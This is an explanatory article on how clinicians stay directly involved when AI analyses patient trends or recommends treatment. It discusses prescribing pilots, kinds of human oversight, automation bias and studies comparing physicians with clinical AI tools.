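# Keeping clinicians directly involved in patient care when AI analyses trends or recommends treatment

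## How AI enters a clinical decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care is software that uses a patient's data to produce conclusions a clinician would otherwise have to reach alone, such as that a scan shows bleeding, that the patient is getting worse, or that a dose should go up. A clinician is any licensed professional who treats patients, such as a physician, nurse or therapist. As this software has spread, medical bodies have defended the principle that AI may inform a decision about a patient's care, but a clinician stays engaged with the patient and makes the decision.

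How much the clinician must do depends on when in the decision the software contributes, and on whether anyone reviews its output before it affects the patient.

### The steps of a clinical decision

Clinicians combine medical knowledge with information about the patient to reach a diagnosis and treatment plan. The work has six steps (history, examination, tests, diagnosis, choice of treatment and follow-up), but clinicians often return to an earlier step when something does not fit.

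A patient's history is their own account of symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and circumstances, and software can now collect much of it. Patients who use the acne app from Nolla Health, a New York company, enter their medical history themselves, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Another company, Atman Health, is developing a system that talks with heart patients and chooses the diagnostic questions most likely to be useful. ARPA-H, the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, funds the work.

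AI plays its smallest part in the physical examination, when the clinician looks at the patient, listens to the heart and lungs, and feels for swelling or tenderness. Nolla's app scans the patient's face and scores acne from clear to severe, but few illnesses are so visible. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, Thomas Buckley, a doctoral student at Harvard Medical School who studies clinical reasoning in AI, includes the physical examination among the tasks that can be hard or impossible for AI. David Liebovitz, a physician at Northwestern Medicine, says in the same article that AI still cannot take in certain cues from tone of voice and body language.

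Software is better suited to tests, because a scan or a blood result is already data. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol (2026) considers more accurate and complete reading of medical images to be AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and says randomised trials have validated it.

To reach a diagnosis, a clinician usually lists the conditions that could explain the findings, called a differential diagnosis, and then narrows the list. epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave standardised cases to 21 large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT). The models were relatively good at the final diagnosis and at management but consistently weak at the differential. Buckley and his co-workers found that models in OpenAI's o1 series outperformed physicians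 across six reasoning tasks, including the assessment of new emergency patients. These results need not conflict, because a model may do worst at the differential and still do it better than many physicians. Buckley wants clinical trials as the next step.

Choosing a treatment means weighing each option's likely benefits and harms in light of what the patient wants. Clinicians already consult AI heavily when making this choice. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of 270 million queries that US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners put to OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. Of these queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their specialty, where they are presumably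 less able to spot a bad answer.

Follow-up covers everything after the first decision, including whether the treatment works, whether it does harm, and when to change it. At this stage, AI can monitor a patient between appointments or take over a routine task such as renewing a prescription.

### What the software produces

AI output relevant to these steps comes in three main kinds. One is trend analysis, which describes or predicts how a patient changes over time. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives the example of a wearable device for a patient at risk of falling. The clinician recommends the device, and the software sends daily summaries of fall risk and near falls and notifies the family or the clinician if the patient falls.

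A diagnostic suggestion names a condition the patient may have. AHRQ's example is software that checks computed tomography (CT) scans, which are cross-sectional X-ray images, and flags those with probable bleeding inside the skull so that radiologists can read them first.

A treatment recommendation proposes what to do for a particular patient. Nolla's app, for example, uses the acne score and the patient's health details to pick from eight medicines for the skin.

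A treatment recommendation can be wrong even when the trend and diagnosis behind it are right, so checking the trend does not verify the recommendation. For example, software might correctly report that a man's blood pressure has climbed for a month and suggest hypertension, but then recommend a drug that he stopped taking last year because it made him faint.

### Decision support and autonomous AI

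Decision support is software that informs a clinician's decision without carrying it out. The CT software is an example because it changes the order in which radiologists read scans, but a radiologist still makes the diagnosis. Autonomous clinical AI takes effect without a clinician approving each case. AHRQ cites IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic retinopathy (diabetic damage to the back of the eye) without a clinician reading the images afterwards.

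A system has a human in the loop when a person must review or approve each output before it takes effect. The same software can run with or without that review, and pilots in Utah show how quickly an operator can plan to drop it. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the first state-approved programme in the United States to let an AI system legally take part in decisions on prescription renewals. Six months later, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every order from Doctronic's chatbot and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

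Nolla's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further by issuing new prescriptions rather than only renewing those a physician once chose. Under the schedule reported by HealthDay, the app must wait for a physician's review before it sends any prescription to its first 100 patients. It then prescribes to another 400 without waiting, and a physician goes over those prescriptions once a week. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% of them once a month. This means that from patient 101 onward, no physician can stop a prescription before it is sent, even if the app has not changed. Nolla's chief executive defends the design by saying that acne creams and gels carry little risk, with redness, dryness and peeling the most likely side effects.

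### Predictive models and language models

In these products, "AI" can mean two quite different technologies. A predictive model takes a defined set of inputs, such as heart rate, age and blood results, or the pixels of a scan, and returns a number or a category. Developers fit it to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Because the model always predicts the same kind of outcome, anyone with the data can check its predictions. If it gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of deteriorating, about 20 of them should deteriorate.

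A large language model learns from a vast body of text to continue a passage word by word. It takes questions and answers them in ordinary prose, so a clinician can describe an unusual patient and ask almost anything. That flexibility makes it harder to test, because nobody can list the questions in advance. A false answer (a "hallucination") can also read as fluently as a true one. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators have mostly used hypothetical or exam-style questions, although physicians now ask these tools millions of real ones every week. Their evaluation uses 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had submitted to OpenEvidence.

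Some developers want a language model to talk to patients without making the final decisions. Updoc, another company with ARPA-H funding, plans to use a separate set of rules, written by clinicians, to check every proposed action against approved protocols before it is carried out.

### How many clinicians use AI

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, surveyed 1,692 of them in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, announced that 81% use AI in their practices. The AMA's full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), divides that 81% into 72% who use at least one application and 9% who are unsure which applications their practice offers. The 72% is therefore the better figure to compare with the 38% who reported some use in 2023, and it is still nearly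 double.

Much of physicians' use of AI is for reading and paperwork. In the AMA's survey, 39% of physicians had AI summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 30% had it draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. These categories may understate AI's influence on treatment, because a physician who asks for a summary of the evidence on a drug is often deciding whether to prescribe it.

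Other surveys found lower use. Doximity, a professional network for clinicians, found that 63% of its physician members were using AI in January 2026, up from 47% the previous April, according to TechTarget's *Survey: AI uptake highest among neurologists, GI physicians*. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries and found that 49% used AI, according to Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*. The surveys asked different groups and defined use differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Only 37% of Elsevier's respondents called AI tools trustworthy, and among American clinicians the figure was 19%.

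Usage records avoid the weaknesses of self-report, at least for a single product. According to Harvard Medical School, OpenEvidence had 355 monthly active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026.

### Who holds the principle and who disputes it

The AMA uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence". Its *Augmented intelligence in medicine* explains that the term stresses the software's assistive role. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "Physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The American College of Physicians also wants AI kept to a supportive role. Thompson (2026) reports in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* that most Americans accept AI input into their care so long as human oversight remains.

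The best-known dissent is by Emanuel and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that for thinking tasks such as history taking and prescribing, AI alone will probably come to serve patients better than physicians who use AI. Two of the four authors have commercial positions in autonomous care, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes. This is a reason to examine their evidence closely, but it does not refute it. Part of their case is that clinicians sometimes misjudge when to trust a model. They may reject good advice or fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of finding and weighing evidence themselves.

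The shortage of specialists is another argument for using AI. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, according to ARPA-H, so for a patient in one of them, the alternative to an AI system may be a long wait rather than a specialist's full attention.

### An example: the woman with heart failure

In a hypothetical case, an AI system monitors the weight of a woman with heart failure who lives at home. Her weight rises by 2 kg over three days. The system reports worsening fluid retention and recommends doubling her diuretic dose.

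In heart failure, the heart still beats but cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, or can do so only at abnormally high pressure. The kidneys respond by retaining salt and water, and the excess fluid collects in the legs, the abdomen and the lungs, where it causes breathlessness. Diuretics are drugs that make the kidneys pass more salt and water as urine. Patients weigh themselves because each litre of retained water adds a kilogram, which can show on a scale before they feel the fluid.

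The system's message combines a measurement, a trend analysis and a treatment recommendation. The measurement is the 2 kg gain, and "worsening fluid retention" is an interpretation of that gain. The interpretation is plausible, because gaining 2 kg of fat in three days would require eating an enormous amount, but constipation, heavier clothes or a different scale can also raise the reading. The recommendation to double the diuretic depends on her kidneys, blood pressure and other medicines as well as on the fluid.

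ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of ADVOCATE, a four-year programme to build AI agents that support heart-failure patients between visits and provide some of their care autonomously. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, the programme's manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, wants the agent to do what a cardiologist could do by telephone, such as increasing a medication or judging whether a patient is in heart failure. ARPA-H also expects the agent to recommend when a human should step in. The developers have 24 months after receiving their contracts to apply for authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States.

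In the invented case, the system is decision support, so the dose does not change until a clinician acts. The clinician has the report and the recommendation but has not yet spoken to the woman. If the system is right and nobody responds, fluid may fill her lungs and put her in hospital. If it is wrong and she takes the double dose, she may lose too much water and salt, faint when she stands up, or injure her kidneys.

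## What direct involvement means

Direct involvement means that the clinician gathers information from the patient, discusses the options with them and decides what to do. The clinician who receives the report on the woman with heart failure could approve the higher dose on screen, telephone her first, or ask her to come to the clinic. A hospital could say that a clinician was involved in all three cases, but a clinician who only approves the AI's recommendation is not directly involved, however carefully they read it.

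Phrases such as "clinician in the loop" do not distinguish between five things: contact with the patient, review of each AI output, supervision of the system across many cases, authority to decide, and accountability for the result. To be directly involved in a decision, a clinician needs both contact with the patient and the authority to decide. Review, supervision and accountability matter for safety, but a hospital can have all three without anyone speaking to the patient.

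### Five kinds of involvement

Contact is an exchange between a clinician and a patient about the patient's illness and care. For the heart-failure patient, it would include asking whether she gets breathless lying flat, has changed her weighing scale, and could cope with more trips to the toilet. A conversation with a chatbot does not count, and *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes a relationship between people from a person's interaction with a machine. A medical student who interviews the woman for practice has contact with her but no other part in her care.

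Review means checking one output for one patient, such as a recommendation to double her diuretic dose. A hospital considering a new system may test it for a while by having physicians grade every recommendation without anyone acting on them. These physicians review each output but do not meet the patients or influence their treatment.

Supervision concerns the system rather than any one patient. The supervisor checks how often the software is right, which patients it fails, and whether it has got worse since the last update. The monthly check in Nolla's acne pilot is mainly supervision, because the physician sees only a sample, after the prescriptions have gone out. A safety analyst could do similar work without treating anyone.

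The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight now relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation. One practical reason to agree, given in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, is that doctors using a system cannot inspect its training data, modify its updates or detect on their own that its accuracy has drifted. The article therefore makes developers responsible for validating updates and hospitals responsible for local testing and monitoring, while the clinician interprets the output for the patient.

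Authority is the power to decide whether an output takes effect. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes power over a single output from power over the system. A doctor may be free to reject a recommendation but have no way to get a recurring fault fixed. A head of department who may cancel any order but never reviews them has authority but no other involvement until something goes wrong.

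Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it does harm. It can fall on a clinician who had little control over the result. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) calls such a clinician a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer part. If a hospital put one physician's name on every automatic order, that physician could be accountable for thousands of decisions without having made any of them.

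### Four test cases

The differences are easier to see in four arrangements, all of which have a clinician somewhere in them.

| Arrangement | Contact | Review | Supervision | Authority | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves 60 recommendations an hour from a dashboard | No | Yes, but brief | No | Yes | Yes |
| A doctor examines the patient, then always follows the AI | Yes | In form only | No | Yes, but unused | Yes |
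| An AI takes the history and a physician reviews its plan later | No | Yes | No | Only over what has not yet happened | Yes |
| A nurse phones the patient but may not change the plan | Yes | Not necessarily | No | No | For the call |

A doctor who reviews sixty AI recommendations an hour on a dashboard has one minute for each, without a break. She can reject any of them and will have to answer for those she approves. But she never hears from a patient, so if the record omits that a drug once made a man faint, she has no way to find out. She also doesn't supervise the system, although she may see more of its output than anyone else in the hospital. To know whether her approvals were right, she would need to learn what happened to the patients afterwards.

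The hardest case to classify is the doctor who examines the patient and then follows the AI, because an observer would see a proper consultation. The doctor is directly involved in the decision if anything the patient said or the examination showed could have changed the treatment. If the doctor would have prescribed the same drug after hearing the opposite answers, the contact may have comforted the patient, but it played no part in the decision. Constant agreement with the AI does not prove that a doctor was uninvolved, because the doctor may have thought each case through and found that the software was right every time.

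*Beyond the Algorithm* describes the risk that clinicians will defer to the software even when they have reasons to question it. If they do, their oversight is only nominal, so they need more than the formal authority to accept or reject its recommendations.

Deferring to an AI tool can also be easier for a competent doctor who has the authority to override it. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives the example of an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the endocrinologist follows the tool, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool proves right.

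When an AI takes the history, the physician's influence depends on when they review the plan. A physician who reads it before it takes effect can change it, but one who reads it a week afterwards, as in the second stage of Nolla's pilot, can only correct what happens next. In both cases, the physician sees answers to the questions the AI asked and may never learn what it failed to ask. The physician can call the patient to fill in the gaps. Patients may also want to start that conversation, and *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* proposes that they should be able to question a recommendation and obtain human review or a further assessment.

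Unlike the doctor who sees only the dashboard, the nurse talks to the patient. She may discover on the phone that the woman with heart failure has felt dizzy since breakfast, which is a strong reason not to double the diuretic yet. Whether this helps depends on how quickly she can reach someone authorised to change the dose. Atiku and colleagues treat a worker without final authority as part of a functioning system if she has an effective way to pass on concerns. On that view, a nurse and a prescriber can together provide direct involvement if the prescriber hears what the patient said before deciding. If the nurse can only type a note that nobody reads, her conversation with the patient does not inform the decision.

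### When oversight is only symbolic

In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint published in *The Lancet* in June 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that human-in-the-loop oversight works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They say clinicians work under constraints that leave them little chance to question an output, so review often becomes a cursory approval, as with the dashboard. AI can also amplify existing inequalities in health care on an unprecedented scale. Some harms fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and oversight built around a single, supposedly neutral reviewer has difficulty detecting them.

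The points about inequality are separate from the point about haste. Suppose software recommends slightly low diuretic doses for older women from one ethnic minority. A clinician reviewing one of these women would see a cautious dose that looks defensible. Spending ten more minutes on the record or visiting the patient would probably not expose the error, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many patients. These points therefore support better supervision, which direct involvement cannot replace.

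Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI as one input among several in their deliberation, that communities control governance bodies that can suspend harmful systems, and that liability move from clinicians towards the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Only the first proposal would directly change what happens between doctor and patient. The researchers also warn that in many poorer countries, where one clinician may care for very many patients, oversight that assumes a human is always available is unrealistic and may add to the risk.

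The Viewpoint draws on political and feminist philosophy and does not measure how often reviews fail, but its main concern is widely shared. AHRQ also cautions that the human-in-the-loop model relies on effective and consistent reviewers, which hospitals do not always have.

### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

If a clinician's presence is not enough, hospitals need a way to tell real oversight from symbolic oversight. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out conditions for real oversight in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, there are four: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene.

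A clinician can have authority over a treatment without being able to intervene in time. For example, a physician who may cancel any prescription, but sees it only after the patient has taken the drug, cannot prevent any harm from that dose. The same problem arises when an AI takes the history and starts treatment before a physician looks at the plan. Even if the physician knows the system well and has time to study the case, the review comes too late to stop a dose already given.

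The dashboard doctor can intervene as long as each order waits for her approval, but she is short of time and may also lack knowledge if nobody has told her where the software tends to go wrong. A minute may be enough to renew a cream that a patient has used for years, but it is unlikely to be enough to double a diuretic for someone with failing kidneys. Atiku and colleagues argue more generally that a reviewer's capacity has to match the particular checking task, so a doctor may be well equipped for some tasks but not others. They developed this idea from 64 Reddit threads, only seven of which concerned AI in documentation or communication, and they present it as a theory for others to test in working hospitals.

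The nurse on the phone lacks the authority that direct involvement requires. A good escalation route would give her some ability to intervene through a colleague, but she would still depend on that colleague's answer.

The doctor who always follows the AI may satisfy all four conditions. He may understand the software, have half an hour for each patient, be free to disagree, and be able to stop the order. Meeting these conditions allows him to oversee the AI carefully but doesn't ensure that he will.

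A physician could provide excellent oversight of an AI system without being directly involved in patient care. They could know the system thoroughly, spend an hour on every output and reject a third of them, yet never speak to anyone whose treatment was at stake. Some accounts come closer to requiring contact with patients. *Beyond the Algorithm*, for example, expects clinicians to judge a recommendation in light of the patient's circumstances, which may not be in the record.

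Hospitals could at least be more exact about the oversight they claim. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* asks institutions to specify who reviews AI-mediated decisions, when, with what information and with what power to reverse them. "A clinician reviews every recommendation" covers only part of this, and it would also be true of the dashboard doctor.

### What clinicians and patient actors accepted

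Lawton and colleagues tested several of these arrangements in a British project called Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation). They gave 21 doctors who worked in diabetes or obstetrics three mock cases each, most with an actor playing the patient. Each case required a decision about either starting insulin or advising a caesarean section. The researchers wrote the simulated AI's outputs beforehand so that they agreed with clinical guidance in some cases, contradicted it in others, and oversimplified the patient's situation in the rest.

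The researchers compared an ordinary consultation without AI with five ways of using it:

- The AI gives a recommendation, which the doctor accepts or replaces after talking with the patient.
- The AI presents useful information, such as the risks of each option, and recommends nothing.
- The AI presents both the information and a recommendation.
- The AI talks with the patient and agrees a plan, which the doctor either signs off or rejects in favour of a consultation.
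- The AI talks with the patient, and the doctor then reads the conversation and the AI's advice before seeing the patient as well.

The doctors generally preferred information without a recommendation. They liked having exact risks to show the patient. They complained that a recommendation was too black and white and could leave out what mattered most to the patient, such as a traumatic earlier birth. They were less keen on reading the AI's conversation with the patient. One found it too wordy, and another expected to have to repeat the discussion so that the patient felt heard.

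When doctors could sign off a plan that the AI had agreed with the patient, all of them chose to bring the patient in instead. One said they needed more information before deciding. This is the study's most direct evidence on the AI that takes a history for later review, and it suggests that doctors resist approving treatment for someone they have not spoken to. But asking for a consultation required almost nothing of them in the experiment, because no actor was waiting to play that patient. A doctor with a full clinic and 60 plans to review might sign more readily.

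Doctors who talked to the patient did not always feel they were exercising judgement. One said that in two consultations they had "acted as like a vessel to communicate the facts" on the screen. The AI had made no recommendation in one of those consultations, so removing the recommendation does not guarantee that the doctor will do more than pass on information.

Another doctor felt "slightly under pressure" to start insulin and would otherwise have continued with changes to diet and exercise. Lawton and colleagues use the case to illustrate "algorithmic deference", in which clinicians follow an AI against their own judgement. But the researchers had designed the AI's recommendation in that scenario to match clinical guidance. The doctor may have exercised less independent judgement and given the patient better treatment as a result, so a doctor who always follows the AI is not necessarily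 giving bad care.

The 13 patient actors were fairly relaxed about the technology. In 41 of 53 consultations they reported that the doctor had not told them about an AI, although that count seems to include consultations that did not involve one. Most did not mind, usually because they trusted the doctor and felt the conversation was about them. Some wanted to be told, especially before a major decision such as how to give birth. They were more likely to hold the clinician than the AI responsible for any harm, whichever arrangement they had experienced.

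These answers come from actors whose own health was not at stake. No actor took part in the arrangement where the doctor could sign off the AI's plan, so the study doesn't show whether patients would accept it. The study is better evidence of what doctors like than of what works. Outside clinicians who read the transcripts agreed with 73% of the outcomes, but Lawton and colleagues give that figure for all the arrangements together. They recommend that AI tools offer information without recommendations until the law on product liability changes, so their advice rests on who would be liable for a mistake as well as on how doctors decide.

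### Whether a call or video visit is enough

Under this definition, a clinician can be directly involved without being in the same room as the patient. A cardiologist can gather information, discuss the options and decide by telephone. The manager of ARPA-H's heart-failure programme already uses a cardiologist on the phone as his standard for the AI agent.

A clinician could learn much of what they need to know by calling the woman whose weight rose by 2 kg. They could rule out harmless explanations for the gain, ask about salty meals and missed tablets, and find out whether she is willing to take more of a drug that will make her need the toilet often. On video, they could also see whether she has to stop for breath mid-sentence. A call can take place the same day. If a rule required a visit, a patient who lives hours from the nearest cardiologist might get no care from one at all.

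Physical presence matters because some evidence can be gathered only by examining the patient in person. A clinician can press a thumb into the woman's shin to see whether it leaves a dent, which is a sign of retained fluid. The clinician can also listen to her lungs for crackles and measure her blood pressure lying down and then standing. These findings could distinguish retained fluid from constipation, or show that a double dose would be dangerous. In Toro-Tobon's example, the endocrinologist had grounds to doubt the AI because she had examined the thyroid herself.

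Physical presence may also matter more when the clinician is supposed to check the software's work. *Why care resists coding* argues that medical AI struggles with the narrative and bodily sides of patients' lives. A clinician who reads only the data the AI has already processed is likely to miss the same things. A telephone call recovers much of the patient's story but allows little physical examination.

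It seems best for the clinician to see the patient in person, or have a colleague do so, when an examination could reveal something that would change the treatment. If the woman sounds well and has good recent blood tests and blood pressure readings, a call is probably enough to adjust her diuretic. If she is dizzy, or breathless while sitting still, someone should examine her that day. A nurse could do this at her home, checking her legs, lungs and blood pressure while the cardiologist talks to her by video and decides on the dose.

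## What contact with the patient adds to the decision

A cardiologist could approve the double dose for the woman with heart failure in a minute, whereas phoning her first might take ten. Defenders of direct involvement give three reasons to take the extra time. The clinician may learn facts that the AI lacked, find out which outcomes matter most to the patient, and build trust that helps the treatment work. An objection to one reason may not apply to the others. For example, the first reason is weaker if the AI asks excellent questions, but patients may still not trust it.

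### Facts missing from the record

The information argument has three premises:

1. The patient holds relevant facts that are missing from the AI's data.
2. A clinician in contact with the patient can obtain them.
3. Some of these facts would change the decision.

Contact improves the decision only if all three conditions are met. If the woman tells the cardiologist about her new grandson, he learns something that was not in the AI's data, but her dose stays the same.

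*Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that classifies a hospital patient who cannot walk on level ground as safe to go home and have physiotherapy there. This might be reasonable given the patient's record, but the patient lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and more stairs up to the bedroom. Asking one question about the patient's home would reveal the stairs and change the plan.

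The second premise is weaker than it looks, because patients do not always tell clinicians what matters. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) reviews research on why. In interviews, patients with complex health needs and primary care physicians blamed short visits, differing priorities and embarrassment. In a study of 6,722 emergency patients, the patient and the physician described the main complaint differently in 32.6% of cases. Patients typically reported two symptoms and physicians recorded one. Some of those physicians may have been right to put the more dangerous problem first, but clinicians can still miss a concern when they talk to a patient.

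How the clinician words a question also matters. In another study that Sorin and Klang describe, 20 family physicians asked patients whether there was "something else" or "anything else" they wanted to discuss. When physicians said "something else", they left fewer concerns unaddressed than in their earlier visits, and the visits took no longer.

### Testing whether doctors know something a model does not

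Comparing the accuracy of doctors and software can be a misleading test of the information argument. A doctor may know something useful and still predict less accurately than the software because she handles the rest of the evidence badly.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose a patient's outcome Y depends on a recorded fact X, a fact U that only the doctor can observe, and some random noise:

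Y = X + U + noise

The software estimates the effect of X precisely but does not use U. The doctor considers both, but she notes only whether each is above or below average, and she makes random errors. The software may predict Y better than she does, but her judgement contains information about U that no software could extract from X alone.

Alur and colleagues test for such information by finding pairs of patients whose inputs to the model are identical. Suppose a doctor admitted one patient to hospital and sent the other home. The researchers swap the two decisions on paper and check whether they then fit the patients' outcomes better or worse. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the model's inputs, swapping should improve the fit about as often as it worsens it. The researchers toss a virtual coin for each pair to decide whether to swap it, and repeat the procedure 1,000 times. If the real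 decisions fit the outcomes better than nearly all of the shuffled versions, the doctors were using information that the model did not have.

They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. For comparison they used the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score calculated from nine characteristics, including haemoglobin, pulse, blood pressure and whether the patient has fainted. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital within 30 days.

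On accuracy alone, the score did slightly better than the physicians, who admitted 86% of patients and made the correct decision for 55%. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60% and would have identified 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the physicians' 99%.

The swapping test gave a different result. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics, swapping the two patients' decisions would have made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in two. It would have made no difference in the rest, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine characteristics, a swap would have been equally likely to make the decisions better or worse in each of the 44 pairs where it mattered, and a split as uneven as 42 to two would almost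 never occur by chance.

This is good evidence that the physicians knew something the score left out, but it doesn't show that they learned it by talking to patients. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which the score ignores even though they make severe bleeding more likely. A patient might tell the physician about taking them, but the record might also list them, and a more capable AI could find them there. The researchers also warn that their method does not extend easily to models with many inputs. If an AI reads the whole record, there may be no two patients with identical inputs, so researchers would need a different test.

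Another problem is that the physician's decision can affect the outcome the researchers use to judge it. An admitted patient may have an urgent procedure partly because she is already in hospital. In these hospitals a separate specialist usually decided on the procedure, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### When the examination creates the AI's data

Contact with the patient can also matter before the AI produces anything, because someone has to collect its data. In an ultrasound scan, the person holding the probe chooses the image that the software will analyse. The angle of view, the pressure on the probe, the focus and the selected region can all change what the model receives (Li and Wang, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*).

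Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*. In Copenhagen, 20 operators scanned the same five patients, each with a thyroid lump. The operators were eight medical students, three junior doctors and nine senior trainees who used ultrasound every week. They assessed each lump themselves, chose an image for software called S-Detect to label "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant", and then assessed the lump again. The researchers used these assessments to work out whether each operator would have recommended a biopsy, and compared the results with the view of three experts.

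S-Detect's accuracy on the same patients ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scanning, and averaged 71.3%. It labelled the one cancer as possibly malignant in only 15% of cases. The operators' biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the software's label and 69.2% afterwards, so it did not help them on average. They changed 11 recommendations, correcting four errors and introducing seven.

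A clinician who received only the label "possibly benign" could not know that another operator's image would have produced the opposite label. Scanning the patient again might help, but reviewing the output more carefully would not.

A skilled technician could do the scanning instead of the doctor who decides on treatment. More skill did not reliably improve the software's accuracy in this experiment, though. Experts rated the senior trainees' technique at 4.3 out of 5 and the students' at 2.6, yet S-Detect was 72.2% accurate on the trainees' scans and 74.4% on the students'. The experiment included only five patients and one cancer, so these percentages are not a safe guide to accuracy across a whole clinic. But it does show that an AI's accuracy can depend on how someone examined the patient. Li and Wang therefore want such systems to check each image's quality and withhold an answer when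 the image is unsuitable.

### If the AI asks the questions

The information argument depends on patients telling clinicians things that the AI doesn't know. One objection is that the AI could ask patients itself. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial of this idea, with 2,069 patients and accompanying carers at two busy hospitals in western China. The researchers randomly assigned some to talk to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist, with or without help from staff, and others to see the specialist as usual. PreA spent about three and a half minutes asking about the patient's illness, then sent the specialist a report with the history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

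Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who had not. The PreA group rated ease of communication with the specialist at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for the other group. Specialists rated PreA's reports far more helpful than those they received for the other patients, but the latter gave only the patient's age and sex, so they were easy to improve on.

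The trial doesn't show that AI can replace the clinician's conversation, because every patient still saw a specialist. Patients who used PreA also spent longer giving information, about 6.7 minutes across the chatbot and the consultation. Some of the benefit may have come from this extra time rather than from the AI itself.

Tao and colleagues also checked whether the reports had influenced what doctors did. They trained a program to tell from a doctor's notes whether the patient had used PreA, and it did little better than chance. The researchers take this as evidence that doctors were not simply copying the AI's conclusions. But the result also means the fuller histories had no detectable effect on the diagnoses, tests and treatments doctors recorded. Many notes had blank sections, so the comparison could have missed real changes. The trial is good evidence that AI can collect a history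 quickly and that patients don't mind, but it doesn't establish that the extra information improved treatment.

In a smaller Boston study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients exchanged text messages with AMIE, a Google system, before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Assessors who did not know the source of each plan found AMIE's treatment plans about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they had met the patients and could read AMIE's conversations beforehand.

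AMIE sometimes drew out facts that the clinic had missed. Sorin and Klang report that the researchers excluded two of the 114 patients who started a conversation, after a concern about pregnancy or mental health emerged that differed from the complaint on the chart. Drawing out such facts is the clinician's role in the information argument, but here software did it. But the study left out many of the patients whose histories are hardest to take. Everyone had a single complaint, had English as their main language, and could use a laptop or desktop computer. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies.

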